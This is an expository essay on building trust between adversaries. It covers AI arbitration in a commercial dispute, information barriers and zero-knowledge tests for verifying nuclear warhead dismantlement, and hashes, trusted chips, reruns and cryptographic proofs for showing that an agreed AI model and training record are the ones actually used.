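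Consent doesn't make a draft more accurate, and some parties consent with little choice. Parties can agree to use the AI Arbitrator before a dispute arises, as Quinn Emanuel notes, so a small subcontractor might accept it in a standard contract that it had no power to negotiate. The AAA's rules seem to let even that subcontractor opt out later, because the case goes to the ordinary process if the respondent doesn't agree when the claim arrives.

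The small sum at stake may justify reliance better than any of the assurances. If using the AI saves the bottler $4,000 in a $40,000 dispute, the bottler comes out ahead unless the AI raises the bottler's chance of wrongly losing the whole sum by more than ten percentage points. If the dispute were over $4 million and the saving were $40,000, an increase of one percentage point would cancel the saving. The bottler could sensibly accept the AI in the first case with little evidence that it is reliable, but not in the second. The AAA announced in 2025 that higher-value claims would follow, and it will need stronger evidence than its reputation to justify reliance on the AI for those claims.

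### Why the award needs a human signature

If the bottler loses and won't pay, the pump maker has to ask a court to enforce the award. US law doesn't clearly define arbitration, and the legal scholar Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that enforcement would be questionable if no human signed off. Most countries enforce foreign awards under a treaty, the New York Convention, but national rules differ, and Sinnott points to a French rule that requires a human arbitrator.

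An arbitrator's signature alone may not be enough to make both sides accept an AI's draft. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled a human arbitrator's award because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the arbitrator's reliance on authorities that didn't exist undermined the award. Parties who use the AAA's service agree to an AI draft in advance, which should make it harder for the loser to complain about the draft. But they agree on the understanding that a person will review it, so an arbitrator who signed without reading it would still give the loser an argument for challenging the award.

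### Do people accept AI decisions?

In a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng, people considered AI judges riskier and less acceptable than human ones, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes. Members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, possibly because they had less confidence in human judges. If so, acceptance depends partly on whom the AI would replace.

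The losing side is the more likely to reject a decision, since the winner has little reason to object. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people on disputed policies. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences, and an interactive display showed these beside the predicted support for each policy. Although all the participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, using the display increased their trust and their sense that the decisions were legitimate. This suggests that a losing bottler would accept an award more readily if it understood the pump maker's side, which the AAA's "brief reasoning" may not explain well enough. But the participants had lost a policy argument rather than $40,000, and the AI explained other people's views instead of judging between them.

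Experience may also make people more accepting. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) reports on a survey by the AAA and the legal research company Jus Mundi, in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who didn't. The survey can't show that using AI creates trust, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it.

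A company may also refuse the AI Arbitrator even though it trusts the system. The bottler, for example, is holding the $40,000, so it benefits from a slower process. Even without such motives, if each side independently accepted the AI in half of all cases, both would accept it in only a quarter. The low number of cases is therefore weak evidence that companies distrust the system.

In March 2026 the AAA launched the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's documents and produces a simulated decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Quinn Emanuel report that the AAA hopes this will ease scepticism. The simulator also lets the bottler check its chances before it consents, and perhaps practise submissions written to sway the model. If the simulated decision goes against it, the bottler will probably refuse the AI Arbitrator. Because each simulation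 uses only one side's documents, both companies might also receive favourable results and agree to the AI Arbitrator, each expecting to win. As with the choice of a neutral, they could avoid this by deciding early, in the construction contract, whether to use the AI Arbitrator.

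## How do rival states come to believe a measuring instrument?

Two nuclear-armed states that agree to scrap warheads and want to check on each other must both trust the same measuring instrument, but each has reason to suspect that the other has tampered with it. Unlike litigants who distrust each other's software, they have no judge above them who can step in.

Suppose the host presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead due for dismantlement. The inspector has to check that the warhead is real, because a host that scraps dummies keeps its weapons. Opening the container or measuring its radiation in detail would help, but could also reveal the warhead's design. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a rival could then model the host's weapons more precisely, and that a leak could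 help others build their own. The US Atomic Energy Commission ran trial inspections in the 1960s. According to a 1969 report on them, quoted in FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, inspectors would learn many classified details "even at the lowest level of intrusion".

Treaties have mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, bombers and launchers. New START, the last treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. According to *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, neither New START nor the earlier START treaty provided for measuring an actual warhead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 came a little closer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes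 a neutron detector that distinguished a banned missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. The detector's reading identified the missile but did not show whether its warheads were genuine. Instruments that could confirm a warhead is genuine exist only in laboratory tests, exercises and proposals.

### A box that shows only a coloured light

The usual solution is an information barrier, which consists of equipment and procedures that take the secret measurement and release only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. The two states first have to agree on what the equipment will test. It can check attributes, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. It can also compare the object's radiation with a template, which is a reading from a warhead of the same type that both sides accept as genuine.

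Even a single light can leak secret information. Reinhardt and colleagues express the ideal as p(X | Y) = p(X), where X is the secret and Y is what the light shows. This means that seeing the light should not change the inspector's beliefs about the secret. This is hard to achieve because whether an object is a real warhead depends on what it is made of.

One study simulated an information barrier for an object that contained caesium and either cobalt or yttrium. The host wanted to hide which of the two it contained, and the barrier showed only "valid" or "invalid". An inspector who already knew that the object was either genuine with cobalt or a particular fake with yttrium would learn from "valid" that it contained cobalt. Identifying the second material takes one bit of information, and one badly designed barrier leaked nearly 0.8 of a bit in the worst case. With a narrower range of accepted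 readings, the same barrier leaked very little and still gave the inspector useful evidence.

Both states have to check the instrument before they use it. Certification is how the host satisfies itself that the instrument is safe and leaks no secrets. The host looks for radio signals, sounds and subtler clues. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the example of a short measuring time, which would show that the source is strong. Authentication is how the inspector satisfies itself that the instrument is genuine and its results are true. Testing it on known samples isn't enough, because the host might have built in what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", which would let the instrument work correctly during tests and give false results afterwards.

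The host's certification and the inspector's examination interfere with each other, so each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument. Suppose the host certifies the instrument and hands it over, and the inspector opens it and finds no hidden switch. The host now has to worry that the inspector added a transmitter, so it takes the instrument back and certifies it again in private. The inspector then has to worry again that the instrument contains a hidden switch.

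Buying a standard instrument from a manufacturer doesn't ensure that both states can trust it. Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that states should treat whoever last had sole control of an instrument as its supplier, no matter who made it. The inspector also can't open the instrument after the measurement, because it may then contain traces of the secret data.

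### The Los Alamos proposal

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, proposed a way to satisfy both sides in 2012. It has six steps:

1. Host and inspector design the instrument together and cooperate as closely as they can in building and testing it. Each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the visit and one or more to take home. The two sides seal the rest together as spares.
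4. At home, the inspector tests its copies however it likes, including by taking them apart, to see whether they match the agreed design.
5. The two sides test the chosen instrument together at the host's site.
6. They use it on the declared object.

The host has private access to every copy of the instrument until the inspector draws one to use, so it knows that none of them will leak anything. The inspector never opens that copy, but can infer its condition from the others it examines.

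The two sides want much the same design, which makes joint development easier. Both benefit from simple, modular equipment with complete documentation. The host cares more that the instrument stores no secret information when switched off, while the inspector cares more about detecting tampering, since the instrument stands in the host's building.

Suppose the host presents ten units that should be identical, and the inspector chooses one at random to use and four others to take apart. A host that has altered one unit succeeds only if the inspector uses that unit, which has a probability of 10%. If the host alters two, the inspector is twice as likely to use an altered unit, but the second altered unit must also escape examination. The inspector takes apart four of the remaining nine units, so the second altered unit escapes with a probability of 5/9. The host's chance of success is therefore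 2/10 × 5/9, or about 11%.

| Units the host alters | Chance that the host succeeds | Chance that the inspector finds an altered unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 8% | 83% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% |

Taking units apart stops the host from altering many of them. If the inspector examined none, the host could alter all ten and be certain to succeed. But examining more units doesn't reduce the chance that a host succeeds by altering only one. That chance is 10% with ten units, and cutting it to 1% would take a hundred. A 10% chance might still not tempt a host, because each attempt carries a 40% risk of exposure. If the host altered one unit at every visit, it would have only a 20% chance of deceiving the inspector before being caught.

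These odds assume that nobody swaps a unit after the draw. The inspector has to guard or seal the chosen instrument until the measurement, in a building that the host controls. The inspector also has to protect the other copies until they reach its own laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities were not well understood.

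The joint test in step five is also difficult. A realistic test needs kilograms of nuclear material, which the host would have to supply, and it's hard to see how anyone could put a sample in the instrument without the host knowing which one it was. A generator of artificial signals could test the electronics but not the detector. A larger gap is that the proposal assumes both states are committed to the treaty, so it doesn't address a state that isn't, which is the kind an inspector would worry about most.

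### Simpler parts and divided supply

Taking a unit apart helps only if the inspector can recognise an alteration. Information barriers are likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, which Kowitt and colleagues say are too small to see with X-ray imaging. They therefore built a barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open one by one. Proposals for AI treaties face the same difficulty in inspecting chips.

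The system fires neutrons at the object and counts those that arrive within agreed windows of time. Arrival time depends on a neutron's energy, and particular isotopes absorb particular energies, so the counts reflect what the object is made of. A row of lights shows the total. Since even the total might reveal something, the host puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Only 15 of the circuit's parts carry the full signal from the detector. In a laboratory test, the circuit distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine component, from plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

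Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still tamper with a part at the factory or in transit. They also haven't dealt with the detector, the power supply or the cables.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, by engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes an instrument divided into a red side, which processes the secret measurement, and a black side, which communicates the result. The host supplies the red side's hardware, so it can be confident that there is no hidden transmitter. The inspector supplies the firmware, the built-in program that turns the measurement into an answer, so it can be confident that the program doesn't always answer yes. Each state also brings its own black side, so neither has to rely on the other's display.

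Each side would still have to check the other's contribution. The inspector's program might leak a secret by varying how long it takes to answer, and the host's hardware might feed the program false readings. But each check would be narrower, because the host would be checking a program for leaks and the inspector would be checking hardware for false data.

### What governments have tried

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. They wanted the agency to monitor nuclear material from weapons programmes. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo explain in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the three parties decided early on to set aside the hardest question, whether the material came from warheads, because confirming this seemed too risky. Inspectors would accept material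 in secret forms without trying to establish its origin.

Even this limited aim needed an information barrier, because every known method would have revealed secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. The experts built a prototype that tested whether an object contained plutonium, had a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.1 or less (a sign of weapons-grade material), and exceeded an agreed minimum mass.

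The experts reported that they had found no technical obstacle, but the initiative ended in 2002 without coming into force. The nuclear consultant Thomas Shea writes that new administrations in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The two countries had also disagreed about what to submit. The Americans wanted to present whole warhead cores, called pits, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood think the initiative's model agreement could still serve as the basis for a future one.

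The three parties never settled how to authenticate the equipment. If the agency built it, the two states might need 18 months to review it. The experts preferred to have the states build several copies. The agency would then take one away to examine and seal the rest, much as in the later Los Alamos proposal. The parties also never agreed on what to do if an object failed the test and an inspector saw a red light.

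In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began researching how to verify that nuclear weapons are dismantled, the first time a state with nuclear weapons had collaborated on such research with a state without them. They swapped roles for an exercise in June 2009, partly to avoid spreading weapons secrets. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling a bomb, and Britain played "Luvania", which sent the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that each country had built an information barrier from a joint design, with a detector and an electronic unit that lit a green or red lamp and then deleted its data. The inspectors used the system four times and got a green light each time.

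Other parts of the exercise went less well. The inspectors had marked their seals with glitter, whose random pattern would show whether anyone had replaced a seal, but some seals began to peel off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and nobody authenticated it. The green light confirmed that the container held the declared material, but did not show that the material came from the declared bomb. The two governments called this the "initialisation problem" and did not try to solve it in the exercise.

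The United States and the United Kingdom could run more realistic trials because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange nuclear secrets, so a faulty barrier would do little harm. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's account of their work from 2000 to 2015 describes blind measurements in 2005, when experts tried to identify objects, some of them classified, in sealed containers. Each technique confirmed certain attributes, but none confirmed them all. Combining techniques gives stronger evidence but may also reveal more of the design.

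In a 2008 exercise, a physicist had to do the information barrier's job by hand. The most ambitious trial came in 2011, after the two countries had spent 18 months playing fictitious states negotiating an agreement. At a working British weapons plant, they dismantled a mock warhead that contained real nuclear material and simulated explosives. The trial highlighted the conflict between certification and authentication. It also showed that one instrument's estimate of plutonium mass depended heavily on assumptions about the object, and that the host, but not an inspector, would know whether those assumptions held.

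The two countries then began jointly developing a radiation monitor that they hoped would satisfy both host and inspector. Because they are close allies, their trials provide more evidence about instruments than about suspicion. Yet even on their first practice visit, in 2002, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) still describes authentication as an open problem in arms control.

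### Procedures that only reassure

Both teams in the Norwegian exercise were highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite the peeling seals and unauthenticated equipment. The two governments reported this confidence along with "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. They also noticed that hosts and inspectors grew friendlier over the week. Friendliness may help people negotiate, but it isn't evidence about what is in a container.

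Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, warn about security theatre, meaning measures that look secure but do little to stop a malicious adversary. They assessed vulnerabilities at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and say they frequently found such measures in nuclear safeguards. They don't think security theatre is always bad. A host that accepts searches and seals shows some willingness to cooperate, even if a determined cheat could defeat each measure. But an inspector who treats this willingness as proof of compliance may stop looking for better evidence.

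Random selection could easily become useless if the inspector loses sight of the chosen instrument. Suppose the inspector draws one of ten instruments, and the host's staff then carry it unobserved into the next room. The host could swap it for a rigged one in a minute, raising the chance of cheating successfully from 10% to close to 100%.

An exercise in which nobody tries to cheat can't show how often inspectors would catch cheating. Brotz suggests testing equipment by having one organisation make designs with and without deliberate alterations and another try to tell them apart. The results would show how often an inspection method misses an alteration and how often it raises a false alarm.

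### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier measures secret information about a warhead and then hides it. In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret information. Their method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested a small version in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

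The method sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead to a set of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the warhead, rather like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host privately exposes the detectors to neutrons in the opposite pattern before the inspection.

Suppose each detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way. If a genuine warhead lets only 300 through to one detector, the host loads that detector with 700 beforehand. If it lets 600 through to another, the host loads 400. A matching warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, so the picture is blank.

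The inspector also learns nothing from the small random differences between detectors. A count of 1,000 normally varies by about 32, its square root, whether it comes from one exposure or from two added together. The inspector could have produced the same numbers at home without a warhead, and so learns only that the objects match.

If a warhead is fake, the picture is no longer blank. Where the fake lets 500 neutrons through and a genuine warhead would let through 300, the detector reads 1,200 instead of 1,000. The picture then reveals something about the objects, and Philippe and colleagues expect this risk to deter some cheating. The risk should also worry an honest host, because a mistake in loading the detectors could reveal part of a real design.

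A dishonest host might load the detectors to match its fakes. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead it believes is genuine, perhaps one it chose from a missile in service. The host brings one set of detectors for each object, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which. Like the blind labelling of documents in the Broiler protocol, random assignment stops the host from treating one object differently from the rest.

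Suppose there is one reference warhead and nine fakes. The host's best plan is to prepare nine detector sets for the fakes and one for the reference, then hope that the inspector pairs the reference with its own set. The chance of that is 1/10. Assume that the test misses a mismatch one time in ten. The host's chance of escaping detection is then 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10), or 19%. If the inspector repeats the whole test with freshly loaded detectors and a new random assignment, the chance falls to about 4%.

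Philippe and colleagues used aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors contained liquid droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck them, so there were no detector electronics for anyone to alter. Matching cubes produced the expected blank result, and the team could detect arrangements that differed significantly. They used only one beam energy and viewed the objects from one direction, whereas a real inspection would need several of each.

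Peter Marleau of Sandia objected that this method's results are hard to trust because the host, not the inspector, loads the detectors and conducts the measurement. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes his alternative, CONFIDANTE, which lets the inspector control the detector throughout.

CONFIDANTE puts a reference object and the object under test on opposite sides of one detector. A cylinder rotates around the detector, and the pattern of openings in one half is the inverse of that in the other. When the cylinder blocks radiation from part of one object, it lets through radiation from the matching part of the other. Identical objects therefore produce a steady count, while a difference makes the count rise and fall. In a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two identical pieces of plutonium dioxide gave a steady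 count and two different objects did not.

Poor alignment could reveal an object's outline. The instrument could avoid this by reducing the data to a single number that shows whether the count is steady enough. The host would then have to be sure that the instrument released only that number, which brings back part of the original problem.

Both methods show only that two objects match, so a dummy would pass if the reference were also a dummy. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) leaves open how to choose a first genuine warhead, because a full answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Taking one from a missile in service is fairly convincing, since few states would arm their missiles with dummies. But reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories point out that the 2014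 method requires the reference to be present at every later measurement, and the inspector must still be confident of where it came from. As a result, the two states might have to guard one warhead together for years.

Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that an inspector may have no way to prove a weapon is genuine without opening it and checking it against a clear guide, and that states therefore have to accept some risk of error.

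### The Warhead Passport

An instrument checks an object on one particular day. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a system that would follow each warhead through its life. They designed it mainly for shorter-range weapons, which past US–Russian treaties largely left out. Their "Warhead Passport" works like this:

1. When a state moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it writes a record of the time, place, operation and other details.
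2. It sends its rival a commitment, a short code computed from the record. The code hides the contents but would no longer match if the state changed the record later. Each record also includes the code for the one before it, which links them in a chain.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the new record follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time.
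4. At agreed intervals, the rival selects some of the codes and asks to see particular details. The owner reveals them, and the rival checks that they match.

Suppose Russia asks about one record of an American warhead and learns that it describes maintenance in Texas. If the treaty's rules require a separate record for every journey, Russia can infer that the warhead was already in Texas at the previous entry. Most other details stay secret. When a state can't follow a rule, perhaps because a blizzard has delayed a train, it marks the record as an exception and explains why. The rival can accept the explanation or raise it with a joint commission.

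Neither country would trust a code computed only with the other's cryptography, so the system uses one American method and one Russian method and joins the two results. To change an old record unnoticed, a state would have to defeat both methods. Using two methods doesn't protect secrecy in the same way, because the rival sees both results and a weakness in either method could reveal something. The two states would also have to set up the proof system together, since a state that set it up alone could keep the secret numbers needed to forge proofs.

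The prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare and generate each proof, but less than 25 milliseconds to check one. At 10,000 updates a day, the states would need about 260 computers like the test machine running continuously, which nuclear powers could easily afford. Thirty years of stored data would take up only about 22 gigabytes.

The proofs show that the records are consistent with one another, not that they are true. A state could leave a warhead out of the system from the start or create a passport for a dummy. Perry and Zhukov answer that the United States and Russia already keep such databases for their own use, and that maintaining a false one could lead a state to lose track of real weapons. Satellites and other intelligence might also expose discrepancies. These are good reasons to think large-scale fraud would be difficult, but a state might still hide a few warheads. The system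 is meant to work alongside inspections, in which a rival could ask to see a particular warhead at the location recorded in its passport. The inspector would then need an instrument that both states trusted to tell whether the warhead was real.

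## How can both sides know that the agreed model is the one that ran?

Suppose the bottler and the pump maker agree on a language model and a prompt for sorting the pump maker's emails. A neutral expert tests both, the companies accept the results, and the pump maker runs the review on its own computers. If it secretly switches to a cheaper model or adds a sentence to the prompt, the bottler can no longer rely on the tests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists similar ways a company that sells access to a model could save money. It could run a smaller model, store the model's numbers less precisely, skip part of the calculation, ignore the end of a long document, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. If it did so only now and then, its customers couldn't tell from the text they received.

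A model is a file that its owner can copy or edit without leaving a mark. An inspector can't seal it like a warhead container, so opponents need another way to link the model they approved to the output they received.

### A fingerprint of the file

A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches, as with the codes in the Warhead Passport. The hash of a model that fills several hundred gigabytes fits on one line, takes minutes to compute and doesn't reveal the model. The pump maker could give the bottler hashes of the model and the prompt on the day they agree, and a neutral expert could later check the files against those hashes.

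If the prompt is short, the bottler could hash thousands of likely prompts and look for a match. The pump maker can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it.

The hash proves that a file is the approved model, but not that this model is the one that ran. The pump maker could keep the approved model on a disk and run another. Even a harmless correction also changes the hash, so the corrected model no longer matches the approved one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that AI developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a signed log of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

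### A signed statement from the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can show which model file a computation used. It is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the processor's owner. The TEE hashes the model and code it loads, then signs the result with a private key stored in the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The bottler checks the signature and compares the hash with the one both companies agreed on.

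TEEs need little extra computation compared with cryptographic proofs, because the chip mostly does the work it would have done anyway. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this efficiency appealing but warn that AI programs inside TEEs can still be open to attack. Song says attestation moves trust to the chip maker. Both sides have to believe that the maker guards its master keys, that the chip's built-in program has no serious flaws, and that outsiders can't work out secrets from signals such as timing. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign a statement that a model ran when it didn't.

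The pump maker is unlikely to manage that, so a TEE might well satisfy the bottler. A state has laboratories, years to try and the chip in its own building. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia didn't design its TEE to resist advanced physical attacks. In November 2024 they rated the feasibility of this check between states as medium and expected it to take one to four years. A rival of the United States would also have to trust an American chip company.

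### Running part of the work again

If both sides trust the same machine, they can rerun a sample of the work on it and compare the answers with the originals. Rerunning 3,000 of a million emails adds only 0.3% to the computing. The pump maker has to allow its emails, prompt and model onto the machine.

Rerunning the agreed model on the same input doesn't always reproduce the original output, even when nobody has cheated. Computers round off long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. Language models magnify the difference because, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, one changed word choice changes every later one. An inspector therefore has to determine whether a mismatch comes from rounding or cheating.

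Su and colleagues have a method for checking the work when a company pays an outside provider to train a model. They run the same honest training on different chips and use the differences between the results to set a limit on acceptable error. A committee then reruns randomly chosen parts of the provider's work and rejects any result that differs by more than the limit. In tests on ten graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), no attack succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limit. The checking added 14.3% to the computation.

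With fixed settings, fewer than 0.5% of honest results failed. That rate is low for a company but could be high for a treaty. If each honest segment had a 0.5% chance of failing, an inspector who checked 100 would see at least one false alarm about 39% of the time, and each false alarm would look like a violation. States would need a second test for any segment that failed. The method also depends on most of the committee being honest, and it doesn't keep the training data private in a dispute. Rival states are unlikely to accept either.

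The fewer segments a state falsifies, the more the inspector must check to have a good chance of finding one. Suppose a state divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 10 of them, perhaps by adding data that a treaty forbids. The inspector picks 100 at random. The state escapes detection only if all 10 false segments are among the 900 that nobody checks, which has a probability of 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 35%. The inspector finds at least one about 65% of the time. Checking 300 raises this to about 97%.

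| False segments among 1,000 | Chance of finding one by checking 10 | By checking 100 | By checking 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 40% | over 99% | over 99% |

The state must hand over hashes of all 1,000 segments before the inspector picks which ones to check, or it could alter those segments to hide cheating. Even with the hashes, spot checks are weak against a state that needs to cheat only once, as the top row shows.

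### Proving the computation

The machine's owner can instead attach a mathematical proof that the output came from the hashed model. To make the proof, the owner turns every step of the calculation into equations between whole numbers, commits to all the intermediate values, and then answers random questions about them. If one equation were false, some answer would almost certainly be wrong. Perry and Zhukov use the same family of techniques for warhead records, but a language model performs billions of steps for every word, and the proof must cover them all.

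The time needed to prove a run has fallen quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg's system, Sable, needs 92.5 seconds on one GPU for a model with 32 billion weights and 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words, about 3,000 words in total), which costs 6.4 cents. This is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model alone. Checking the proof takes about 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

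At that price, proofs would be affordable in a large lawsuit. LinkedIn's tool sorted 204,444 documents. If each document, with its prompt and answer, came to 4,096 tokens, proving every decision would cost about $13,000. One GPU would need about seven months, but a hundred GPUs could finish in just over two days. Proving a random sample of 3,000 decisions would cost about $190.

Both sides rely on the mathematics and on a checking program that each can run on its own computer, so neither has to trust the chip, its maker or the person operating it. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have and that any random choices came from an agreed starting number, so the owner can't keep rerunning the model until it gives a convenient answer. But the proof starts from the text the model was given. If the pump maker deletes a paragraph from an email before the model reads it, the proof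 will still be valid.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that such a proof would reveal a secret model after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg also describes, does hide the weights. It works on a model with 400.7 billion weights and processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only the token after the window. Song puts the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what a normal installation needs to read the same text.

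Hiding the weights suits the customers of AI companies, who know what they asked but can't see the model. In discovery, the bottler and the pump maker could choose a model that anyone can download, but the pump maker won't show the bottler the emails that the model rejected, so a proof that the bottler can check only by reading those emails doesn't help. A neutral expert could read them and check the proofs, but with a public model the expert could also just rerun the work.

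Song's main objection is that these systems replace the model's decimals with whole numbers, so the proof covers the whole-number version and not the one customers normally use. In Sable, the two versions rank the same next token highest 86.3% of the time, although on two standard tests of other models the scores differed by less than two percentage points. This is a serious problem for a company that already sells a model. Opponents choosing a model for one case can avoid it by testing and running the whole-number version from the start.

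FlashProve-Next, Song's alternative, leaves the original model running and proves randomly chosen pieces of its work. Its default settings accept an output even if almost half of the computation was wrong. That would be far too loose for a treaty, though it may be enough to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times the work. The system is also slow, taking about 450 seconds in one test on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

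*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes furthest in trading certainty for speed. The machine commits to a record of the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. One check could miss a small change, but many checks would probably catch someone who cheats regularly. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights, which a company that keeps its model secret wouldn't want.

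Proofs of training are much further from covering a full run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving each 512-token piece takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. A run on a trillion tokens has about two billion pieces. At the slower rate, one machine would take about 8,000 years to prove them all, so a state could prove only a random sample of them.

### Two designs for rival states

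The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, published a design in 2025 that combines several of these checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that two states could check each other's data centres like this:

1. Both states inspect the computers in a declared data centre and then monitor them, so that nobody can rewire them unnoticed.
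2. The host sends the inspector a commitment, such as a hash, for each computation. It covers the code, the data and the model.
3. The host later brings the actual files to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and guard together. Computers there check the files against the commitments.
4. The same computers test whether the computation followed the treaty. The inspector can add tests that the host never sees.
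5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The commitments could come from TEEs in the AI chips, or from separate narrow-purpose devices that record all the traffic on the data centre's network. Because such a device does one simple job, it doesn't need the fastest chips, and the two states could make it together in an older factory, much as MacArthur and colleagues propose for a warhead instrument. Harack and colleagues think that states could design and install these devices in as little as several months. They say that nobody can verify compliance with rules for data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would probably be enough. They also acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of the network method.

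Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would use a data centre of this kind to replay training. The host records the data, settings and random numbers used in the run, and saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. The shared data centre starts from one copy, repeats the next segment of training and compares the result with the next copy. The run has to start from random weights that the inspector can reproduce. Otherwise, a state could disguise one large run as several small ones, each continuing from the last.

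In November 2024 they rated replay as moderately feasible within one to five years, and the shared data centre within one to six. Security may be the hardest part, because the record contains everything needed to copy the model. They compare its sensitivity to that of nuclear weapon locations.

Scher and Thiergart add that it may be impossible to know whether the declared record is the only one that could have produced the model. A state might train on forbidden data and then construct an innocent record that ends at the same weights. Every segment of that record would pass the replay, no matter how many the inspector checked. They don't say how hard it would be to construct such a record, but they consider it unclear whether replay would catch a determined cheat.

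An accurate record also doesn't show what else the host's chips were doing. The inspector has to add up the chip time used by the declared work and check whether enough is left for a secret run. This is hard because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations without this repetition might use 1.5 × 10²⁵ with it. A state could claim it needed the extra operations but use them for something else.

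### Recording the training as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that records training as it happens, which makes it harder to invent a record afterwards. Training consists of many small updates to the model's weights. For each update, the program stores short fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so the trainer can't remove or reorder entries later. After each update, a calculation that the trainer can't predict determines whether the program repeats that update. In the tests, it repeated about 1% of updates.

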